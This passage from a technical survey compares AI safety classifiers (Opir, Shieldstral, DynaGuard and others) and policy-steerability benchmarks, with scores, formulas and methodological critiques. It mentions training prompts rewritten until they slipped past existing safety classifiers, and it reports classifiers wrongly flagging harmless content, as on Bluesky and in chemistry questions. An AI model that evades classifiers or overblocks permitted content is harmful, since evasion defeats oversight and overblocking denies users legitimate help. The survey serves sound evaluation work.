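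A language model wrote 30 unsafe prompts for each entry in the list of harms. Other prompts were repeatedly rewritten until they got past existing safety classifiers, and a panel of three language models checked that they were still unsafe. Opir's training data also includes harmless examples that mention sensitive subjects, generated responses and translations, and parts of the Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard training sets. The main English training file has 426,356 examples.

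LeanGuard's labels are fixed in its classification heads, so a new label requires more training. Opir, like GLiGuard, takes the names of the candidate labels as input along with the text. The encoder reads them together and produces a vector for the text, $z_t$, and one for each label, $z_i$. The same scoring function $g$ compares the text with every label:

$$p_i = \sigma\bigl(g(z_t, z_i)\bigr)$$

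Here $\sigma$ turns a raw score into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a marketplace adds the label "ticket touting" and checks the message "Front row, face value £40, yours for £300". If the raw score is 1.5 for "ticket touting" and −0.4 for "violence", the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.40. Only "ticket touting" passes a threshold of 0.5.

This can work for a new label because the encoder has already learned some of what the words mean, and the scoring function isn't tied to particular labels. During training, the software shuffles the labels, removes some, adds unrelated ones and replaces others with synonyms, so the model has to use the labels' wording and can't rely on a fixed list. A short label still can't include all the exemptions in a written policy.

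On other organisations' categories, the largest Opir model averaged 54% accuracy over 17 sets, ahead of GLiGuard's 40%. The Opir model reached 83% on WildGuard's categories, which were partly in its training data, but only 48% on OpenAI's. The two smallest Opir models, with fewer than 100 million parameters, only decide between safe and unsafe.

### Opir's accuracy and speed

Stepanov and Smechov compared 11 classifiers on 12 tests of labeling items as safe or unsafe. The score is the average of the F1 for safe items and the F1 for unsafe ones. The table separates four tests from Aegis and WildGuard, which contributed training data to Opir, from the other eight. The time is the median for one text of 1,024 tokens.

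| Classifier | Aegis and WildGuard tests | Other eight tests | All twelve | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opir-multitask-large | 89.8 | 75.8 | 80.5 | 26 |
| Opir-edge-multilang | 91.3 | 62.3 | 72.0 | 16 |
| Opir-edge | 85.7 | 50.7 | 62.4 | 9 |
| GLiGuard 300M | 77.4 | 65.0 | 69.1 | 29 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 84.1 | 78.9 | 80.6 | 98 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.4 | 70.7 | 74.6 | 91 |

Over all 12 tests, the largest Opir model scores almost the same as Nvidia's much larger Nemotron model and is nearly four times as fast. Opir's developers claim first place in their conclusion, but their results put it second. On the eight other tests, it is three points behind, and the smallest models do much worse. Opir-edge-multilang has the best score in the table on Aegis and WildGuard but loses 29 points on the rest.

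Some of that drop may come from harder tests, and two multilingual tests put the English-only models at a disadvantage. But Nemotron loses only five points, so much of the small models' apparent accuracy probably comes from familiarity with the two datasets. Stepanov and Smechov used only the training portions but don't describe checking them for overlap with the test prompts.

They also report no false positive rates. The nearest evidence comes from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The largest Opir model chose the right category for 50% of the main set and 33% of a harder one, compared with 73% and 54% for GLiGuard. The errors also include wrong categories and missing answers, so the error rates aren't false positive rates. The developers still name OR-Bench as Opir's main weakness and plan to add similar examples to its training data.

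The timings are given without the hardware they were measured on, so they are useful only for comparing the models with each other. Even so, a classifier that takes 9 to 26 milliseconds could check live chat.

### Synthetic examples compared with human-written ones

Of these developers, Sharma and colleagues came closest to comparing synthetic and human-written data. They retrained their classifiers without the synthetic harmless examples but kept a fixed pool of other harmless conversations, which Anthropic had collected through contractors. Including the synthetic examples improved detection of harmful requests by over 40%. The classifiers apparently did not learn the boundary between permitted and forbidden chemistry from general harmless conversations.

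This supports writing harmless examples for each part of a policy, but it doesn't show that a model writes better ones than people do. The synthetic examples were on more relevant subjects, and they also enlarged the training set. A direct comparison would have people and a model write the same number of examples for the same subcategories, then test the results on real messages. HaloGuard and Opir both mix synthetic text with collected data, and neither team measures their effects separately.

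Adding more synthetic data can also make a classifier worse. Anthropic used a model to invent jailbreaks for training, but many of them did not get an answer to the harmful question, and including them lowered performance. The harmless examples from the same process were sometimes so close to forbidden content that they made the boundary between the two less clear, so Anthropic left this data out of its chemical-weapons classifiers.

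An average error rate also makes it hard to judge how closely synthetic prompts resemble real ones. The chemical-weapons classifiers that raised refusals on general traffic by only 0.38 percentage points blocked an additional 3.4% of real users' chemistry questions. Their false positive rate was 26% on a set of very difficult chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% on an easier set. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors, which suggests that the errors were partly due to limited ability in chemistry, not just gaps in the synthetic data.

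## How Shieldstral learns from pairs of similar policies

Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter classifier from the French company Mistral, learns from pairs of similar policies. Many of its training examples pair the same harmful text with two policies, only one of which the text breaks, so the correct answer depends on which policy the model receives. Operators can then supply their own policy with each request, as they can with CoPE and gpt-oss-safeguard. HaloGuard instead learns from pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and the boundary between them stays fixed after training.

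Mistral published the method in *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, July 2026) and released the weights that August under the Apache 2.0 licence. The team fine-tuned Ministral 3B, a general-purpose model that accepts text and images. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) lists 3.8 billion parameters in total and calls the release a public preview. The classifier runs on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026).

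### A policy as a yes-or-no question

Every request starts with the same system message, which tells the model to answer only "yes" or "no". Three fields follow. For a forum of student writers, they could look like this:

| Field | Purpose | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Sets the context and how strict to be | You moderate a forum for student writers. Apply a moderate standard. |
| Query | States the policy as one question | Does this post describe passing off someone else's work as one's own? |
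| Document | Holds the content | I copied my history essay from a website and put my name on it. |

The format closely resembles the one in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026), which describes a model that ranks search results using the same three fields and almost the same system message. Both models estimate how well a document matches a query.

The score is calculated as for other classifiers that answer in words, here from the logits of "yes" and "no":

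$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the logits are 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82. Only the difference between the logits matters, so 3.0 and 1.5 give the same score. The default threshold is 0.5, so the software flags the content whenever "yes" has the higher logit.

A high score means "yes", which isn't always the same as "harmful". For example, an operator can use the same model to count refusals by asking whether a chatbot refused each request.

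Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* recommends asking about one policy at a time. A platform that wants separate verdicts on 20 policies therefore has to send 20 requests, whereas CoPE-B-S1 could cover all 20 in one request. The platform can instead list several categories in the instruction and ask Shieldstral whether the content is unsafe, but the answer then doesn't show which category the content fell into.

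### Turning public datasets into questions

Shieldstral's training set has about 54.1 million examples. About 45.2 million come from public text datasets, 4.4 million are synthetic texts with contrasting questions, and 4.5 million include images. There must be far fewer distinct texts, because one text can appear with many questions.

Public datasets such as ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation disagree about what is harmful. Calvi and colleagues wrote separate software for each dataset to convert its labels into questions and answers. They also gave each dataset a level of strictness and put it into words in the instruction. Jailbreak examples come with a strict instruction, general safety and hate-speech data with a moderate one, and data on the quality of chatbot responses with a lenient one. A language model wrote many versions of each instruction so that the classifier would not depend on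 one wording.

This lets the classifier reconcile labels that would otherwise contradict each other. However, strictness varies with the dataset, so "strict" also signals that the text is probably a jailbreak. The classifier could learn that association without learning to judge the same text more severely when told to be strict. Calvi and colleagues don't report a test that changes only the strictness, so operators should check that the strictness instruction works on their own content.

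Each harmful text then produces several examples. Suppose a dataset contains a comment that insults older people. Is the comment unsafe? Does it contain an insult? Does it insult older people? The answer to all three questions is "yes". The answer is "no" if the question is whether it promotes drug use or insults a religious group. These "no" examples are hard negatives, since the comment is harmful but does not break the policy in question. Calvi and colleagues also included harmless texts and asked whether they were harmful.

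There are many more possible "no" questions than "yes" questions, so the team repeated the "yes" examples with different wording. The hard negatives can also be wrong. If a dataset labels a message only as fraud, a question about illegal activity might get the answer "no" even though fraud is usually illegal. *Iris Content Guard* describes how the company Reflection avoided this problem when it trained its own classifier. For each harmful text, Reflection used at most one category as a negative, always an unrelated one, and left the other unlabelled categories out of the training calculation.

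To catch labelling errors, Mistral had an open language model check the labels, both for overall safety and for individual categories. The team removed examples whose labels didn't match the model's, rather than relabelling them. This removes many obvious errors, but it can also remove borderline texts that the original labellers got right and the model got wrong. Mistral acknowledges that some noise and bias remain.

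### One harmful text with two answers

Most public datasets use broad categories, so the team generated more examples that require finer distinctions. It merged 11 existing taxonomies into one with 73 narrow categories, grouped into 11 broad classes. The team then gave a language model a safe text, a target category and a similar "sibling" category. The model rewrote the text to violate the target but not the sibling, and wrote a question about each category.

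For example, the safe text might be "I finished my history essay last night", with plagiarism as the target and piracy as the sibling. The rewritten text could be the post in the table above, "I copied my history essay from a website and put my name on it." This produces two training examples:

- Does this text describe passing off someone else's work as one's own? Yes.
- Does this text describe copying films or music illegally? No.

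A classifier that only recognised misconduct would give the same answer for both policies in a pair and get one wrong. The software can also add a "yes" example for each broader category, such as one covering all misuse of intellectual property, without having the language model generate another text.

CoPE's training also gives one post opposite labels under different policies, but many of those policies cover the same subject and disagree about where the limit is. Shieldstral's sibling policies cover different kinds of misconduct, so the classifier can answer both questions above by recognising that the text is about an essay and not a film. It can do this without applying an exemption, such as one for a student who quotes a website and names it. That might be enough to separate plagiarism from piracy, but not to apply a policy with detailed exceptions.

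The synthetic texts are also all harmful in some way. They include no equivalent of HaloGuard's harmless twins, so Shieldstral's harmless text examples come from the public datasets.

### Merging the checkpoints

Calvi and colleagues trained two versions of the classifier, one on public data alone and the other on both public and generated data. They then merged the two with Ministral's instruction-following version, using weights of 0.3 for the version trained on public data alone, 0.6 for the one that also used generated data, and 0.1 for Ministral.

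The method is spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, which combines two sets of weights at a time. If $u$ and $v$ are the weights written as long lists of numbers, $\theta$ is the angle between them and $t$ is how far to move from $u$ towards $v$, then

$$\text{slerp}(u, v; t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,u + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,v$$

Averaging two weight vectors can produce a shorter vector. If two vectors of length 1 are at right angles, their average has a length of about 0.71, while the midpoint from spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) has a length of 1. Checkpoints that start from the same model usually have weight vectors that point in nearly the same direction, so the two methods often give similar results.

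The team compared the checkpoints on Aegis 2.0 and on a model-written validation set of narrow categories. The base model answered "no" to every validation example and was right 37.8% of the time, so "yes" is correct for about 62% of them. This split makes it possible to estimate the share of "no" examples that each checkpoint wrongly flags. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns refer to the validation set.

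| Model | Aegis 2.0 F1 | Precision | Recall | F1 | "No" examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 88.5 | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 | under 10 |
| Public and generated data | 87.1 | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 | about 50 |
| Merged model | 88.0 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 | about 12 |
| Answering "yes" every time | – | 62 | 100 | 77 | 100 |

Calvi and colleagues emphasise that the generated data raised F1 by 23.3 points, from 61.1 to 84.4. The starting score was lower than the 77 a program would get by always answering "yes". The first checkpoint had learned something, since nine in ten of its flags were correct, but it missed more than half of the violations.

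The generated data fixed the low recall, but the classifier then flagged about half of the texts that did not break the policy in question. The sibling questions were supposed to prevent this mistake. Merging reduced the share to about one in eight and raised accuracy from 77.6% to 86.1%, but lowered recall by nine points. Much of Shieldstral's ability to tell similar policies apart therefore appears only after merging. A higher threshold might have produced some of the same improvement, because the first checkpoint answered "yes" too rarely and the second too often, but the paper doesn't show how the results change with the threshold.

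The team also compared LoRA with retraining all the weights. The validation scores were close (84.4 for LoRA and 83.9 for full retraining), so the team chose LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources. The paper doesn't report results for a model trained on the generated texts without their sibling questions, so the gain may come partly from the additional texts and subjects, not only from the contrast between the questions.

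### Results on public tests

Shieldstral averaged an F1 of 84.9 on text, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 20 billion parameters. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* lists 69.1 for Llama Guard 4 and 54.7 for ShieldGemma. The table shows F1 scores, in per cent, for some of the individual tests.

| Test | Shieldstral 3B | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Qwen3Guard 8B | Nemotron 3.5 4B |
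|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 84.1 | 79.8 | 75.6 | 72.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.4 | 84.0 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| Aegis 2.0, prompts | 86.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 86.3 |
| Aegis 2.0, responses | 87.2 | 75.2 | 86.2 | 84.9 |
| RTP-LX, prompts | 70.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 | 86.1 |
| Average over all text tests | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 83.3 |

These are good results for a model that fits on one ordinary graphics card, but the settings Mistral chose for the other models favored Shieldstral more than is apparent. Mistral averaged Qwen3Guard's scores in strict and loose modes. In Qwen's own tests, Qwen3Guard in loose mode alone came close to Shieldstral's scores on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. Mistral also ran gpt-oss-safeguard at high reasoning effort, which Kazemi Rad and colleagues found to be its least accurate setting.

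The team kept all the test examples out of training but doesn't name the public datasets it trained on. If those datasets included the training portions of these benchmarks, Shieldstral would have learned the benchmarks' labelling conventions, which would help explain its 12-point lead over gpt-oss-safeguard on Aegis 2.0 responses.

Mistral lists 12 supported languages and warns that reliability varies between languages and subjects. On prompts, F1 was 91.4 in English, 83.5 in Chinese and 77.9 in Arabic, which are all supported, and 55.5 in Indonesian, which is not. The scores for responses were much more even, with 88.4 in English, 87.1 in Arabic and 94.1 in Indonesian. An operator in Indonesia might therefore use Shieldstral on a chatbot's responses but would need another model for users' prompts. Mistral also says that encoded or transliterated text and very long documents make the classifier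 less reliable. It trained the model on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and advises operators to stay within that length.

Calvi and colleagues describe Shieldstral as much more efficient than a reasoning model because it produces only one token. This is clearly an advantage when users are waiting, but it may not always save computation. *Iris Content Guard* estimates that Shieldstral needs about a third less computation per item than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at high effort, but about a third more than the same model at low effort. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token, so a short chain of reasoning adds relatively little computation.

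### What the adaptability set measures

Ordinary benchmarks don't show whether a classifier can apply a new policy, so Calvi and colleagues built a test set from a second taxonomy. It has 12 broad classes, 26 subcategories and 52 leaf categories, the narrowest level, with one fixed question for each of the 90. They designed it separately from the training taxonomy, so the names and groupings differ. For example, the training taxonomy divides hate and harassment into 15 narrow categories, while the test taxonomy has four.

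In training, one text came with two questions. In the test, one question comes with two texts, as in this invented pair:

| Text | Does this text describe plagiarism? |
|---|---|
| I copied my history essay from a website and put my name on it. | Yes |
| I watched the new film on a pirate site. | No |

A language model wrote both texts from the same safe original, and another model discarded examples whose labels it classified as wrong. For the final test, the team used different models and original texts from those in training.

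On this set, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored an F1 of 94.1, Nemotron 3.5 scored 91.8 with reasoning turned on, and Shieldstral scored 91.3. A model that flagged every text would score about 67 if half the answers were "yes". Qwen3Guard, which cannot use the question, scored between 63 and 72 on most of the broad classes. Shieldstral's much higher score is good evidence that it does use the question. Different models generated the texts, so it is also unlikely that Shieldstral did well just by recognising one model's writing style.

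The set shows much less about policies that depend on a difficult distinction. The model that generated each negative text was instructed not to use any terms related to the target category. In one pair from the paper, a question about whether people can control gravity with their minds becomes a text about physical violence in one version and a text about kidnapping in the other. A real account of a kidnapping would often mention force, but the instructions kept such details out. A classifier can separate the two texts by matching the subject of each to the subject of the policy, much as a search engine does.

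ShieldGemma's results support this reading. The model averaged only 54.7 on the ordinary text tests, but its F1 on the adaptability set was 98.6 for hacking and 99.0 for identity theft, both higher than Shieldstral's. A model can evidently do well on many of these questions and still classify ordinary content poorly.

By the Shieldstral team's own comparison, 10 of the 12 broad classes in the test set also have a loose counterpart in the training taxonomy, so the set mostly tests new names and groupings for familiar harms. A rule against film spoilers, or one that allows wellness advice but forbids diagnoses, would be a harder test of adaptability.

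The hardest questions may be those that group harms in an unusual way. Shieldstral scored 92.2 on espionage and 95.3 on terrorism, but only 74.4 on "state security", the subcategory that contains both. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 91.1 on that subcategory, perhaps because it could work out in writing what the term covered. But on attacks against groups, it scored 65.0 and Shieldstral scored 93.9. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because Mistral doesn't give the number of examples per category, and one subcategory had only a single example.

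Both texts in every pair are supposed to be harmful, so the set can be used to test whether the classifier confuses plagiarism with piracy, but not how often it flags a harmless post.

### Shieldstral under other people's policies

Majumdar and colleagues tested Shieldstral on their human-labelled posts from Bluesky, using the platform's own policy. Reviewers judged 2.7% of the random posts to be violations, while Shieldstral flagged 34.2%. It caught 96% of the violations, but only 7% of its flags were correct, which gives an F1 of 13%. One of Mistral's general-purpose models, given the same policy, flagged 9.7% of the posts and had an F1 of 35%.

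The test differs from the use Mistral recommends. Bluesky's long policy covers many kinds of content, while Shieldstral works best with one question about one policy. Many posts also contain images. Asking a separate question about each rule might reduce the false alarms. But the general-purpose model was given the same policy and flagged far fewer posts, so the policy's length alone doesn't explain the result. Shieldstral's training may have made it too likely to answer "yes", since the team repeated the "yes" examples and harmful content was far more common in the data than on a social network.

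Reflection found a different sign that Shieldstral does not always follow the policy it receives. It gave Shieldstral and five other models the same 14-category policy and tested them on public benchmarks. With the original labels, Shieldstral had the highest average F1, 81.9 on requests and 85.3 on responses. Reflection then removed the items whose labels two language models judged to conflict with the policy. A classifier that followed the policy should have improved, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b rose from 72.2 to 88.6 on requests. Shieldstral rose only from 81.9 to 87.4, and its score on Aegis 2.0 responses fell from 85.0 to 82.9.

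The most likely explanation is that Shieldstral had learned the benchmarks' definition of harm and kept applying it when the policy was different. Reflection has an interest in the comparison because it has a competing classifier, though it sells no licence for that classifier. It also used two of the models it tested to choose which items to remove. Even so, the pattern fits the training data, 84% of which came from public text datasets with their existing labels.

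An operator who gets too many false alarms can raise the threshold, but recall may drop sharply. On Reflection's own test set, Shieldstral wrongly flagged 17.4% of safe requests at the default threshold and caught about 70% of the harmful ones. When Reflection raised the threshold to lower the false positive rate to 5%, Shieldstral caught only 40.4% of the harmful requests.

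## Tests that change the policy and keep the content

Shieldstral's tendency to apply the benchmarks' definition of harm showed up only because Reflection compared the classifier's scores with and without the items on which the policy and the labels disagreed. A test with a single policy can't reveal this tendency, because a classifier can score well without using the policy if the policy resembles the standard it learned in training. A better test presents the same content under different policies and checks whether the verdict changes when it should. Zentropi uses the term "steerability" for a classifier's ability to adjust its verdicts to the policy.

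### What a classifier scores if it ignores the policy

Suppose an online marketplace is choosing between two policies. Policy A forbids the sale of all knives, while policy B makes an exception for kitchen knives.

| Listing | Correct label under A | Correct label under B |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting knife, £30 | 1 (violation) | 1 (violation) |
| Chef's knife, barely used, £20 | 1 (violation) | 0 (no violation) |
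| Saucepan with lid, £10 | 0 (no violation) | 0 (no violation) |

A classifier that ignores the policy gives the chef's knife the same verdict under both policies, so it is right once and wrong once. The same happens with every listing whose correct label flips between the policies, so the classifier scores exactly 50% on those listings, however many it flags.

Listings whose label stays the same under both policies can hide this failure. Suppose the marketplace tests 1,000 listings under both policies and only 100 of the labels flip. A classifier that ignores the policy but makes no other mistakes gets 1,900 of the 2,000 verdicts right. Its accuracy is 95%, although it has failed on every listing whose label depends on the policy. The listings whose labels flip therefore need a separate score.

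A stricter measure, like OpenAI's multi-policy accuracy, counts a listing as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under both policies. On listings whose correct label changes between the policies, a classifier that ignores the policy scores 0% and one that guesses at random scores 25%.

The test also needs policy edits that leave the correct label unchanged. Without them, a classifier that changed its verdict after every edit would appear to be following the policy. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model trained on all four cases: unsafe content that becomes safe under the edited policy, safe content that becomes unsafe, unsafe content that stays unsafe, and safe content that stays safe.

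### Zentropi's steerability scores

Zentropi's Policy Steerability Benchmark (2026) measures how well a model follows different policies on the same content. The table shows the scores Zentropi published in October and November 2026, next to the average F1 from its ordinary test of CoPE-B-A4B and other models.

| Model | Steerability | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.777 | 0.78 |
| CoPE-B-S1 | 0.766 | – |
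| gpt-oss-120b | 0.724 | 0.75 |
| CoPE-B-A4B | 0.634 | 0.81 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.622 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.516 | 0.75 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.045 | 0.52 |

A classifier that ignored the policy would get 0.5 on flipping items if the benchmark measured plain accuracy. Llama Guard 4 scores far below that, so the benchmark probably uses a stricter scale, perhaps one that gives credit only if a model judges an item correctly under every policy. On such a scale, a classifier with fixed categories would likely score near zero, and 0.777 would not mean that 78% of verdicts were correct.

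The two columns rank the models differently. CoPE-B-A4B has the highest F1 in the table but is less steerable than gpt-oss-120b, even though it was trained on contradictory policies. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 performed almost identically in Zentropi's ordinary test, with 95% recall for both and precision of 68% and 65%. But their steerability scores differ by 0.26, a gap that an operator who expects to change its policy often could not have predicted from F1.

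Zentropi built the benchmark and sells access to one of the models tested, CoPE-B-S1, which does not come first. The November announcement doesn't give the number of test items, so the gap of 0.011 between the top two models may be due to chance. The announcement also leaves out gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, the most obvious open-weight rivals, so it is hard to assess Zentropi's claim that CoPE-B-S1 is the most steerable model of its size.

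### Removing, reordering and rewording rules

A tester can also flip an item's correct verdict by deleting rules from the policy. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took unsafe examples and removed only the rules that each one broke, which changed the correct verdict to safe.

After the rule against the content was removed, Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to the correct verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained specifically to apply user-supplied policies, switched in only 36% and in most cases still called the content unsafe.

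When Li and colleagues removed the entire policy instead, all three models called almost everything safe. The models responded to having a policy, but their verdicts often didn't depend on the specific rule that the content broke. The cruder test of removing the whole policy would, on its own, have made them seem to be following it.

The deletion test only changes labels from unsafe to safe, which favours a model that tends to answer "safe". This may explain part of Qwen3-4B's advantage, because its F1 with the full policy was 27%, compared with 57% for DynaGuard. The test also assumes that the labellers recorded every rule an example broke. If they missed a second violation, "unsafe" would still be the right answer after the first rule was deleted.

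Other edits to a policy should not change the verdict. When Li and colleagues reordered the rules, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77%, although some of its verdicts changed. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four language models on 150 records of AI agents' actions and found that rewording a policy without changing its meaning also altered verdicts. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four to rewording under one policy and the most sensitive under another, so a result for one policy may not hold for another.

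Test results also depend on how the two policies differ. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested models on the same inputs under pairs of criteria. The clearest failures came when one criterion concerned the author's intention and the other whether the content would help someone do harm. For example, a news report that explains a fraud in enough detail to copy could be acceptable under the first criterion but forbidden under the second.

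### DynaBench: rules that have little to do with harm

Researchers at the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One built DynaGuard and a benchmark for it, DynaBench. The benchmark has 543 handcrafted test conversations between users and business chatbots (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025, *DynaGuard*). Its policies have a median of 10 rules, such as "Do not give discounts", and a maximum of 91. None of the test rules appear in the training data.

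Like Shieldstral's adaptability set, DynaBench keeps the policy the same and changes the conversation. The team wrote short descriptions of how a chatbot breaks or follows each policy, and language models helped turn them into dialogue. The test still shows whether a classifier uses the policy, because a classifier relying on a general sense of harm would have no reason to flag a discount. Some policies also forbid language that ordinary taxonomies allow, or allow content that those taxonomies might forbid, such as anatomical terms in a medical service.

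The table compares F1, in per cent, on DynaBench with the average over six ordinary safety benchmarks.

| Model | Six safety benchmarks | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-8B | 81.5 | 22.0 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.1 | 73.1 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 72.1 | 13.1 |

GuardReasoner scores about the same as DynaGuard on ordinary benchmarks but 51 points lower on DynaBench. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning, so reasoning alone doesn't enable a classifier to adapt to a new policy. It scored higher on DynaBench without reasoning, at 51.1.

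Hoover and colleagues found that training Qwen3-4B on varied policies raised its DynaBench score far more than training it on ordinary safety data. The original model scored 26.7, a copy trained only on ordinary safety data scored 33.3, and a copy trained only on the varied policies in DynaBench's training set scored 75.4. The same team developed the training and test sets in the same format, so these results don't show that the improvement extends to policies written by others.

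The labels appear reliable, but human annotators checked only 25 of the test conversations. They agreed with one another on all 25 and with the benchmark's labels on 24.

### SafePyramid: exceptions and invented terms

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, argue that some of DynaBench's rules, such as "Never use emojis", test whether a model can check general instructions more than whether it can apply a safety policy. Their own benchmark has 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots in ten areas, including privacy, fraud and sexual content. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty:

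- **L0** has an average of 16 rules that the model can judge independently. About half are distractors, which concern the same subject but do not apply to what the chatbot did.
- **L1** keeps those rules and adds exceptions and conditions, for an average of 29 rules.
- **L2** has a similar structure but expresses the rules in invented concepts that the policy itself defines. It has an average of 33 rules.

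In one privacy conversation, the chatbot breaks an L0 rule by explaining how to use a named person's social-media posts without saying that this is general information and not legal advice. In L1, an exception waives the rule because the user is under deadline pressure, but it requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer has approved the work. The chatbot doesn't do this, so it violates the exception's requirement instead.

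The model has to list every violated rule, usually about six per conversation. Let $G$ be the correct set of violated rules, $P$ the model's set, FP the number of rules it wrongly included and FN the number it missed. The model's answer matches at threshold $\tau$ if

$$\max(FP, FN) \leq (1-\tau)\,|G|$$

The main score, the rule matching rate (RMR), is the share of answers that match, averaged over thresholds of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. At a threshold of 1, the two sets must be identical. If there are six violated rules and the model misses one, its answer matches at 0.7 and 0.8 but not at 0.9 or 1, so it earns half credit. If it misses two, it gets nothing. A second measure, the rule disagreement rate (RDR), adds up the individual errors in all cases and divides them by the number of rules that appear in either set:

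$$\text{RDR} = \frac{\text{total } FP + \text{total } FN}{\text{total rules in } P \text{ or } G}$$

Most guard models can't return a list of rules, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which they asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant parts of the policy. The table shows RMR in per cent.

| Model | Input | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 70.7 | 56.8 | 32.9 |
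| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whole policy | 73.8 | 51.1 | 31.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 56.8 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule | 64.5 | 69.9 | 32.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule | 65.3 | 64.7 | 27.2 |
| FlexGuard 8B | One rule | 46.9 | 25.8 | 10.0 |
| DynaGuard-8B | One rule | 17.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

gpt-oss-safeguard-120b almost fails on L1 when it receives the whole policy, but it comes within about five points of GPT-5.5 when it judges one rule at a time. The model can evidently apply an exception if something else has already found the rule to which it belongs. For an operator, this is a reason to split a long policy and keep each rule together with its exceptions. The drawback is cost, since a policy with 29 rules then needs 29 checks.

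GPT-5.5 found the exact set of violated rules in 54.0% of cases on L0, 35.3% on L1 and 12.9% on L2. Its RDR and the average number of violated rules imply that it misjudged only about 4% of individual rules on both L0 and L1, and 6% to 9% on L2. Most of its drop in exact matches from L0 to L1 therefore seems to come from having more rules to get right. The same calculation for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b gives an error rate of 6% to 8% on L0 and at least 11% on L1, so the exceptions and conditions made individual rules harder for it to judge.

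On L0, a common mistake was reacting to a word without checking who had said it or whether the sentence denied it. When the chatbot quoted or rejected a claim, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated the claim as the chatbot's own. On L1, models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, although other details in the conversation ruled it out.

Reasoning helped most with the difficult policies. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting barely changed its RMR on L0 but increased it by 5.5 points on L1 and 14.5 on L2. This may explain why reasoning adds so little on standard benchmarks, which rarely require a model to work through exceptions.

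SafePyramid's scores exclude cases that a model refused to answer. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of cases, and an operator would have to count those as failures.

### Who writes the labels

Language models wrote almost all of SafePyramid, and a majority vote of three models decided each label. The model that wrote a policy did not vote on the labels for that policy. Experts then reviewed random samples and agreed with the models more than 90% of the time. They removed the cases they disputed, but errors in the unreviewed cases remain.

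Even a few label errors matter when a model has to get a whole set of rules right. If 2% of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect model would match the full set in only about 72% of L0 cases and 51% of L2 cases. GPT-5.4 wrote the policies for L0, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote those for L1 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote those for L2, so some of the difference between levels may come from the writer's style. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are closely related to models that wrote and labelled the policies, which could give them an advantage.

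DynaBench's test labels depend more on people, because the team decided in advance how each conversation would break or follow the policy. But DynaBench has far fewer test cases, and it doesn't keep the content fixed while the policy changes. The deletion test keeps the content fixed and needs no new labelling, although it covers only the simplest kind of policy change.

### Where the rankings disagree

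Classifiers with fixed categories consistently do badly in these tests. Different versions of Llama Guard come last on DynaBench and on Zentropi's benchmark. Results for models that accept a policy vary much more between tests. DynaGuard-8B has the best score in its developers' comparison on DynaBench, but it does worst of the three models in the deletion test and comes fourth of five guard models on SafePyramid.

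Results for general-purpose models also differ between the two benchmarks. Zentropi scored GPT-5.4 far above Claude Opus 4.6. On a 900-case subset of SafePyramid, GPT-5.4 averaged an RMR of 56.0, and the slightly newer Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 55.2. The newer Claude model may be better at following policies, or the benchmarks may measure different skills. Zentropi's test uses different stances on the same content, while SafePyramid mostly tests whether a model can keep track of many interacting rules.

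An operator can run its own small test by writing two versions of its policy that differ in one clause, then collecting posts whose correct label differs between the two versions. With 100 such posts, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points. That is precise enough to detect a classifier that ignores the clause, but not to choose between two models whose scores differ by only a few points.

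## How Roblox's voice classifier detects abuse in live speech

The gaming platform Roblox has released a voice classifier whose only input is a short audio clip. Its categories are fixed in training, so operators cannot adjust it with a written policy. In return, it is small and fast enough to monitor thousands of live conversations at once.

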